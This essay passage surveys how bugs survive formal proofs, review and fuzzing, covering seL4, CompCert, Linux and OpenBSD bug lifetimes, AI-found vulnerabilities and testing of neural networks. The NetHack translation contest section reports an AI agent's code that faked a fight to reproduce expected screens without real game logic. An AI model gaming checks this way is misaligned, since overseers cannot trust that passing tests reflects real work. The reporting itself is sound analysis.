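### Bugs outside the proof

Several of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program crash the system. The program could keep its permission to use memory after the kernel had disconnected that memory, then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The flaw was in every earlier version for one family of 32-bit Arm processors, including versions with a proof. The proof did not rule out the flaw because it assumed that cache operations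 were correct. An attacker needed fairly broad permissions, which the usual frameworks for building seL4 systems don't give to components.

A second flaw let one program overwrite another program's value in a processor register. It also affected verified versions, because the proof assumed that the kernel switches correctly between programs. A third flaw, in a version for Intel-type processors that had no proof, let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full powers.

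A later release fixed more problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. They were in versions without proofs and in parts of verified versions that the proofs do not cover, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Users therefore need to know which versions have proofs. A developer explains in *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, that every C function in a verified version either has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption or is never called by the kernel.

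The proved part has stood up well to attack. A US defence research programme used seL4 in an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The programme's red team, which had broken into earlier versions of its test vehicles, received full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. It could not break out or affect the rest of the helicopter. Klein, Andronick and colleagues say this doesn't prove security.

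Testers have looked harder for bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert's development at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs. They translated each program with different compilers and compared the results, much as SQLite's developers compare databases.

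Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's mistranslations came from outside the proof. Some were in the part that first reads the C code, which had no proof at the time. Others arose because the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After CompCert's developers fixed these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more mistranslations. The ordinary compilers all had bugs in the middle stages, where they rearrange code to make it faster, and CompCert's proof covers those stages.

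Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected each program to the network and operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate their work.

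In all three cases, proof removed the kind of bug it covered, and the remaining bugs were mostly at the boundaries between proved and unproved code. Testers can concentrate on those boundaries, which are much smaller than the whole program. The bugs in the specifications are harder to deal with.

### AI-written proofs

Most of the cost of the seL4 proof was human labour, and AI can now do much of that work. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

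In 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The work took 11 days, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for it. Claude proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines in the language Lean. Anthropic describes the run as largely autonomous. By line count, Claude wrote the equivalent of nearly six seL4 proofs a day. However, proofs in different languages aren't directly comparable, and AI may use more lines than a person would.

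Anthropic has also applied the method to working software, in a project with the verification company Theorem. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, Claude turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library, would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Rocq, a separate proof checker, verified them.

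The attempt to prove the libraries safe also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would be unlikely to try that case, but the proof had to cover it. Claude corrected the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

The report gives no cost, so we can't compare it with seL4's $362 a line. The project also had a much narrower goal. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, while these proofs mostly show that a library won't crash. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor and in a simulated version of Linux. But the project covered 123 libraries, and until recently a proof about even one would have taken specialists substantial work.

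If the proof checker is sound, nobody has to read the proof, which would be impossible at 180 million lines. Checkers are much smaller than the proofs they check, but they can also have bugs. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean's checker briefly caused it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026. A second, independent checker gives some protection against such bugs. The seL4 Foundation thinks a wrong assumption is much more likely than a mistake in checking.

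### Who checks the specification?

Several start-ups hope to use AI to prove that ordinary applications are free of bugs. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how the application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

A specification can be wrong because it leaves something out. Suppose the specification for a function that returns the larger of two integers required only that the result be at least as large as both. A function that always returns 2,147,483,647 would satisfy it, and a proof checker would accept the proof. That omission is easy to notice in a one-line specification, but a similar one could be less obvious in the specification for the program from the code review experiment that let employees buy minus five days of holiday. If that specification had required only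 that the charge equal the number of days multiplied by the price, the program would have been provably correct and would still have paid employees for negative days.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a cynic could say their proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They replied that the specification is easier to check because it uses simpler ideas and, written in the same notation, is a third as long as the C code. A completed proof also rules out whole classes of bug, such as following a reference to nowhere.

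Trying to prove that a specification has the properties people care about can reveal some of its errors. After the 2009 proof, the seL4 team set out to prove that one program can't learn another's secrets without permission. They found that the kernel's scheduler, which decides which program runs next, could pass information between programs through its decisions, even though it met its specification. The team replaced the scheduler, and the secrecy proof took about 41 person-months. The proof still depends on how secrecy is defined, and the team's definition leaves out timing.

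People still have to read a specification and decide whether it describes what they want. At the rates Fagan gave for IBM, four people would need about 370 hours to inspect and correct the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification. That is far less than the 20 person-years the proof took, but the IBM inspectors were programmers reading ordinary designs and code, and far fewer people can read a specification in formal logic. Those who can are also likely to overlook the same kinds of mistakes as code reviewers do, especially missing requirements.

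AI can help find the missing requirements, but an experiment from December 2026 suggests that finding them is harder for AI than using requirements it already has. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects, including SQLite. Each bug broke a rule about what the program should do. The model used several methods, among them informal proofs of correctness.

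| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| AI code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Stating the rule also gives the model a hint about where to look, which may explain some of the improvement. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the bugs by code review without being told the rules, so models are getting better at working out what a program is supposed to do. But a model that infers the rules from the code may mistake a programmer's error for the intended behaviour, so someone who knows what the program is for still has to check them.

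Anthropic's project on open-source libraries largely avoided this difficulty, because almost everyone agrees that an image decoder shouldn't crash. To prove that the decoder also produces the right picture, someone would have to write a specification of the image format and compare it with what the format's designers intended.

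## How long do bugs survive in software that passed these checks?

Most infrastructure software has no proof of correctness. Programmers review, test and fuzz it before release, then keep finding bugs in it for years. Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can estimate how long each bug was in the code before somebody fixed it.

### Dating a vulnerability

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++ and identified the change that fixed each one. They defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it.

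It is hard to tell when a bug was introduced, because nobody records it at the time. The researchers estimated the date with "git blame", a command that shows when each line of a program last changed. They ran it on the lines that a repair removed and on the lines around those it added, then averaged the dates, giving more weight to changes that came up often. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced by hand, the method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for individual vulnerabilities were often wrong by two years or more, but the errors mostly cancelled out in large groups.

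The average lifetime was about four years, with large differences between projects:

| Project | Vulnerabilities | Mean lifetime in years | Median in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the browser behind Chrome) | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video) | 277 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| tcpdump (network monitoring) | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
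| All 11 projects | 5,914 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A long bug lifetime doesn't prove that a project checks its code badly, because lifetimes rose and fell with the average age of a project's code. A program that hardly changes can have only old bugs. In the four projects where the researchers compared the age of vulnerable code with that of the code as a whole, the vulnerable code was younger on average. They took this as evidence that looking for vulnerabilities does some good.

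### Survivors after ten years

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve up to about 11.5 years, which covers 94% of them. If the mean is m years, the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t years is

e^(−t/m)

| Mean lifetime | Still there after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Chromium) | 8% | 0.7% |
| 4 years (all projects) | 29% | 8% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 49% | 24% |

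The 8% is close to what the researchers observed, since a tenth of all the vulnerabilities lasted longer than 9.6 years.

When lifetimes follow an exponential curve, a vulnerability's age does not affect its chance of being discovered. With a mean lifetime of four years, a vulnerability has a 22% chance of being fixed in the coming year, whether it is new or ten years old. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that the vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find. Within Linux, Firefox and Chromium, they found no significant difference in lifetime between types of mistake. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the evidence from fuzzing, where each further vulnerability takes exponentially more fuzzing to find than the last. Possibly the hardest vulnerabilities are missing from their data because nobody has found them yet.

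The researchers also looked for an effect of modern fuzzers, which open-source projects widely adopted around 2016. They expected bug lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers found old bugs, and then to fall. For the years 2011 to 2020, they compared Linux vulnerabilities involving memory, which fuzzers are good at finding, with all other kinds and saw no difference in trend.

Fuzzing is still useful. Linux developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by one fuzzer, syzkaller, and most of those never received an entry in the vulnerability database, often because the developers fixed them before the next release. Fuzzers also kept improving. One researcher reported bugs in Linux's USB code in 2017 and more in 2019, and a different team then found others with a new tool. Average lifetimes stay high if each new tool finds more old bugs.

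### 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel

A later study, *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026), covers ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the change that introduced it. Qu collected all 125,183 such pairs of fixes and original changes from the kernel's history and calculated the time between them. This avoids guessing a bug's origin from the age of the lines of code, but it relies on the developer having named the right change.

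The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. These are much lower than the figures for Linux vulnerabilities in the table above, probably because Qu's records include many minor bugs that developers caught before or soon after a release. Only 158 of the records contain an official vulnerability number.

The kernel bugs had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years, but 4.2% lasted ten years. An exponential curve with the same mean would leave 0.9% after that time. Only 13.5% of bugs lasted five years, but 31% of those went on to last ten. So most kernel bugs are found quickly, and one that has gone unnoticed for five years is probably of a kind that is hard to notice.

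Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average, while attempts to use a missing value lasted 2.2 years. This appears to contradict Alexopoulos and colleagues, but Qu classified the bugs by searching for keywords in developers' descriptions. A follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), left about 68,000 bugs unclassified. All eight types in Qu's original list have means above 2.1 years, so the unclassified bugs must be shorter-lived on average. The result for race conditions is still plausible, because ordinary tests seldom control the order of events.

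One of the oldest bugs lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. It began when a developer repaired a part of the kernel's network code that could get stuck. The repair removed a line that lowered a counter, which records how many parts of the system are using a piece of memory. In one situation the kernel then raised the counter twice and lowered it once, so it never released the memory. This slow leak could eventually stop the system from shutting down a container (an isolated environment for running programs). A developer had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

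### The bugs nobody has found

Both studies can measure only bugs that somebody has found and fixed, which can make lifetimes look far too short. Suppose programmers add 100 bugs a year to a new program for ten years, and bug lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. After ten years, they will have found 213 of the 1,000 bugs, and those 213 will have lasted 3.1 years on average. A researcher who looked only at the repairs would conclude that bugs last about three years, even though 787 were still in the code.

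Qu's data have other gaps. Only about 28% of the kernel changes that mention a fix carry the tag, and Qu suspects that the tagged changes involve more serious bugs than the rest. The kernel's current records start in April 2005. The longest lifetime in the study, 20.7 years, spans the whole period from then until Qu collected the data in January 2026, so that bug may be older.

The start of the tag itself causes a bigger problem. Qu's figures seem to show that developers have become much faster at finding bugs:

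| Year the bug entered the kernel | Bugs | Mean lifetime in years | Fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 | 69% |

Qu points out that a bug from 2022 can't yet be ten years old, so the falling averages are weak evidence of progress. Qu considers the last column a fairer comparison and calls its rise from 0% to 69% real progress.

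A simpler explanation for the 0% is that when a bug introduced in 2010 was fixed within a year, the fix had no tag, so Qu's search could not find it. Kernel developers agreed on the tag at their 2013 summit, according to an October 2013 message quoted in a reply by Haggerty (2013). *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release*, a table compiled from the kernel's history, lists no tagged fixes in the four versions released in 2010, though later fixes trace bugs to 448 changes in those versions. Only bugs that lasted until about the end of 2013 could enter the data, which also explains why the mean for 2010 is so high. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025), a separate analysis of 90,760 fixes, largely avoids this problem because it starts with the version released in November 2013.

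The 31% for 2014 is probably too low as well, if developers were still getting used to the tag. The rise from 54% to 69% between 2018 and 2022 is better evidence, but people have had four fewer years to find the bugs from 2022 that take a long time to find. If they eventually find about 3,100 more of these, the share for 2022 will drop back to 54%. Developers may well have become faster, but these figures do not show by how much.

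### Does code get safer with age?

Old code should gradually become safer if people keep removing bugs from it and seldom change it otherwise. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tested this in 2006 on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They followed the code for seven and a half years, starting with the version released in May 1998.

People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, and 87 of them (62%) had been in the code from the start. That is roughly in proportion to the amount of old code, since 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since 1998. Reports of the original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, but finding half of them took at least 2.6 years. A reliability-growth model estimated that people had found 68% of the original vulnerabilities, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

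Ozment and Schechter could not tell how hard people had searched for vulnerabilities, so a fall in reports could mean that fewer vulnerabilities were left or that fewer people were searching.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 and added Firefox. The number of known vulnerabilities per million lines fell over time in both programs. It showed no clear trend in newly written code, so the improvement came from repairing old code, not necessarily from writing safer new code. Part of the fall must be an illusion, because people have had less time to find the vulnerabilities in recent versions.

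The median vulnerability in OpenBSD lasted 477 days, and 90% lasted less than 7.3 years. Shi and colleagues dated each vulnerability from the most recent change to the faulty lines, which tends to understate lifetimes. Both studies also missed a vulnerability that was in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2026, because nobody had found it yet.

### Two old mistakes

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several that it found, including the one in OpenBSD. According to Anthropic, that vulnerability had survived for 27 years in an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure.

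The mistake was in the code for TCP, the protocol that reliably delivers most internet data. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiving computer confirms which have arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver confirm later stretches of data when an earlier piece is missing, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps.

When a confirmation arrived, OpenBSD checked that the confirmed stretch ended within the data it had sent, but did not check where the stretch started. This was usually harmless. The same routine could also delete a gap from the list or add one at the end. If a single confirmation made it delete the only gap and then add another, it would try to attach the new gap to one that no longer existed, and the computer would crash. That looked impossible, because the stretch would have to start both before the gap and after the last byte already confirmed.

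But the byte numbers have only 32 binary digits and start again from zero when they run out. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which works only if the numbers are fairly close together. Similarly, on a clock face, we can tell that one o'clock is later than eleven o'clock only if we know the two times are less than six hours apart. Because of the missing check, the program could receive numbers too far apart to compare, and then both "impossible" conditions could be true at once. Like the midpoint bug in binary search, this one came from treating computer integers as ordinary numbers. To find the bug, a reader also had to connect two mistakes that were each harmless alone.

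The second bug was in FFmpeg, which many video services use to read and write video files. A common video format divides each picture into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number, which can be at most 65,535, and FFmpeg's programmers used that value to mean "no slice yet". But the program counted slices with a 32-bit number and no upper limit. In a picture with enough slices, one would get the number 65,535, and FFmpeg would treat an empty position in the table as part of that slice. It would then write outside the memory it had set aside and crash.

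Real videos use only a handful of slices per picture, so normal use would never reveal the bug. The confusion dates from 2003, and became a vulnerability when the code was reorganised in 2010. Human reviewers and every fuzzer missed it for the next 16 years, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. A fuzzer that looks for new branches probably wouldn't keep adding slices, because the program does much the same thing with 60 slices as with six. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the bug as critical and thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

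### What the search cost

Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and ran the program to test them. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, they assigned each run a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial reports.

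A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

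These sums are comparable to the price of hiring two penetration testers for two weeks. They exclude the cost of the experts Anthropic hired to check reports before sending them on. In 89% of 198 reports they reviewed, those experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model.

The model also found crashes in software that fuzzers test continuously. It made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects and caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories. Two earlier Claude models each caused between 250 and 275. Many of these crashes are not serious vulnerabilities, but the comparison shows how much the number of known bugs depends on the tool used to find them. Better tools will also find old bugs that the studies of lifetimes could not include, so the published average lifetimes are likely to rise.

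### A hundred thousand in a year

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the company gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools.

Many other people were also using AI to search for vulnerabilities. CVE is an international list that assigns numbers to public vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. At that pace, the total would have reached about 107,000 by 5 December. The website CVE.ICU counted slightly fewer, 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 entries,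 about 0.5% of the total.

Software makers also reported fixing more vulnerabilities. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft's fixed a record 622, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security.

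These numbers show how many bugs had survived the review, testing and fuzzing that these companies already did. A rising count doesn't mean software is getting worse. Most of these bugs were presumably there in 2025 as well, and fixing 1,400 vulnerabilities makes an operating system safer.

### Who repairs them?

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a VulnCheck review described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

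Nobody has published the cost of clearing this backlog. If a maintainer needs one working day to understand a report and to write, test and release a repair, the 4,866 reports would take about 20 person-years, or $3 million at the $150,000 salary used earlier for reviewers. That is about $600 per report, slightly more than the roughly $500 it cost to find each problem in OpenBSD. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, since some repairs change one line and others require a new design. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, so the limit may be their spare time.

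Hurried repairs can also fail. In January 2024 a Linux developer noticed that the kernel's network filter did not properly check the lengths of certain fields. He added a check, though he had not managed to cause a crash. A year later a security researcher found a way around it, and the developers had to repair the same code again, as Qu recounts. Repairs can also introduce new bugs, which is how the 19-year-old memory leak began.

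### The few that attackers use

Maintainers could leave many of these bugs for later if they knew which ones attackers would use. VulnCheck finds evidence of attacks for only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports nearly the same share for vulnerabilities found with AI, 14 out of 1,061. Only one of the 126 Glasswing vulnerabilities that had CVE numbers at that point was known to have been used in an attack.

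The 1.4% share is down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to iXBT, although people often describe it as steady. It fell because the number of published vulnerabilities grew faster than the number that attackers used. In the first half of 2026, the first number rose by 45% and the second by 10%. Attackers evidently do not need most of the vulnerabilities that researchers find, and software makers found many of the new ones in their own products before anyone else did.

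The evidence therefore suggests that old bugs are common in carefully checked software and that most of them do no known harm. But VulnCheck can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and recent vulnerabilities have had little time to attract attackers. Among vulnerabilities with known attacks, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The percentage also covers only deliberate attacks, and the memory leak in Linux could stop a server from working properly without any attacker.

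A low percentage can still mean many victims, because one vulnerability in a widely used product can affect thousands of organisations. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritise repairs using evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is and how much its failure would harm the business, as well as severity scores. This prevents an attack only if the repair is made first. VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities in 2025 with new evidence of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). For 29% of them, the attacks had started on or before the day their CVE entries appeared.

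## Which of these checks can be applied to a neural network?

Any check that needs only a running system can be applied to a neural network. Performance testers can send it requests and time the answers, as they would with a database. Red teams can attack it, and they often succeed, because changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a network name the wrong object. Other checks need readable code or a specification, and a trained network may have neither. People kept finding old bugs in Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg because they could go on reading the code, running it and comparing the results with what the code should do.

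### Counting the methods that no longer apply

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, lists 83 methods for developing software. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated what share of the standard's verification methods (such as inspections) and testing methods engineers could still use in two situations. They gave a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one.

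| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the program, but it has no specification | 50% | 52% |
| The program has a specification, but people can't interpret it | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians lacks a full specification, and people can't interpret it, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can be applied to it.

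In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that about 40% of the 34 techniques for a single software component do not apply to machine learning at all. This figure counts techniques, not the bugs that each would find, and some of the lost techniques don't matter. One is a rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, but a network has no variable names to confuse a reader. Other techniques apply unchanged. For example, engineers can still test boundary values, or damage some weights at random to see how this affects the system.

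### Reading a network

The nearest equivalent to code review is interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. Researchers look for inputs that make a particular neuron's output high. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a network that sorts pictures, early layers pick out edges and colours, and later ones pick out noses, wheels and headlights.

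This knowledge could support a kind of review. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer who could understand how a pedestrian detector works might notice bad logic even without a specification, because everybody knows what pedestrians look like. If the detector relied on the painted stripes of a crossing, the reviewer would expect it to miss people who cross elsewhere.

In large language models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use methods such as dictionary learning, which breaks the activity of many neurons into patterns that are easier to name. Each name is a guess until researchers test it, for example by changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes as expected.

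There is no accepted figure for how much of a large model mechanistic interpretability explains. One demanding test would be to replace part of the network with the simplified explanation and measure how much of the performance remains. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older forum discussion, a sceptic complained that the field's explanations failed to account for much of models' performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) later described what remained unsolved, and its more than 20 authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers can examine particular mechanisms in a network, but they can't yet read the whole network and report that they found no mistakes.

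### Ordinary code that nobody reads

David Bau, who co-wrote *Open Problems*, argues that programmers now face the same difficulty with ordinary code, because AI writes more of it than they can read. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents translate NetHack, a dungeon game of 442,901 lines, into JavaScript. The organisers replay 88 recorded games, half of them secret, and check whether each translation draws the same screen as the original after every keystroke.

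In one game, a pony bites a zombie and destroys it. Two entries, Xeophon and Lockwo, displayed the correct screens. Lockwo's code rolled dice for the damage, subtracted it from the zombie's hit points and removed the zombie when it had none left. Xeophon's code checked whether the attacker was a saddled pony, rolled the dice without using the result, printed the expected message and deleted the zombie.

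| After the fight | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points on removal | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |

Any reviewer who saw Xeophon's code would reject it, but it was somewhere in 130,000 lines that an agent had written in five weeks. At Fagan's rates, a team would need about 7,700 working hours to inspect them all, or nearly four years of one person's time.

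Owen Lockwood, who ran the Lockwo entry, had changed the original game to record hidden facts, such as each monster's position and hit points. His agent compared these with its own values after every keystroke to find the first difference. Bau concludes that when code is too long to read, people should decide which hidden facts matter and build tools that expose them. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Xeophon did much worse on the secret games than on the public ones, and Lockwo's score fell far less, but Xeophon still had the higher total score.

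Lockwood's method also required the original game, which gave him the correct value of every hidden fact he recorded, and a neural network seldom has an original to compare it with. Once Bau knew where to look, a few lines of JavaScript were enough to show that the fight was fake, but he would learn nothing from a few of a network's weights.

### Tasks without a full specification

Functional tests need a specification and an oracle. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The definition "a person on foot" leaves out somebody in a wheelchair, leaves unclear whether a child on a scooter counts, and doesn't define which arrangements of pixels show a person. They cite evidence that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that people also need examples. Engineers use machine learning for such tasks because the rules are incomplete.

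Partial specifications are possible. For example, a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall would remove some false alarms, but would not reveal a pedestrian the network had missed. The training examples can't replace a full specification. The specification for binary search covers every sorted array, while a training set covers only the pictures in it, and dangerous situations are often rare among them.

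"Answer helpfully" is even harder to specify. Two good answers to the same question may have no sentences in common, and an answer that helps a nurse may mislead a patient. Developers can write partial rules, such as one that forbids a summary from including names that aren't in the original. People can also rate the answers, but they may disagree.

Testers usually need people to label the right answer for each input, which is slow and sometimes difficult. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional may have to run a file to tell whether it is malicious. They avoided labels by giving the same input to several networks trained for the same task and comparing the outputs, much as SQLite's developers compare results from different databases.

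*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes another substitute, in which a tester slightly changes a picture that the network classifies correctly and expects the same answer. Pei and colleagues found a driving network that correctly steered left in one picture but steered right, into a guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker. These methods can't detect a mistake that all the networks share, or one that occurs only on pictures unlike any that people have labelled.

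### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues also wanted to measure how much of a network their tests exercised. Ordinary code coverage was useless because for most of their networks a single random input ran every line of code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that one test can reach 100% if any activity counts, because every neuron does some computation on every input.

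Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore, a tool that searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made networks give different outputs. It found thousands of mistakes in 15 networks, averaging one a second on a laptop. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures of coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

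The success of such tools did not show that coverage was useful, because the tools also searched for errors directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this search was the more likely reason for their success. Inputs that fool a network are so common that a search can find them without high coverage.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They modified two standard methods of attacking networks so that the attacks also raised coverage, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative link. Higher coverage also tended to make the test pictures look less natural. The researchers warned against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests,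 though they did not call it useless. They counted only errors caused by deliberate attacks, so the result may differ for other errors.

Retraining gave no better support for neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests chosen for coverage, but higher coverage did not bring a matching improvement in the networks.

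No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. "Surprise adequacy" measures how much a test differs from the training data, and NLC measures how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried old and new measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures were mostly responding to novelty. They tracked variety better, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups. A tester can therefore use them to notice that the tests are too alike, but not to estimate how many errors remain.

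### Repair by retraining

When a programmer changes `>` to `>=` in the free-delivery line, the answer changes only for members who spend exactly $100. A test with that total will then catch the mistake if it returns. When a network gets a picture wrong, a developer usually adds that picture and similar ones to the training examples and trains the network again. This can change any of the weights, and because the network uses the same weights for other pictures, its answers for those may change too.

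Salay and colleagues warn that a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. Even retraining on the same examples may produce a different network. The new network may behave much like the old one, but engineers will find it hard to reuse parts of the earlier safety assessment.

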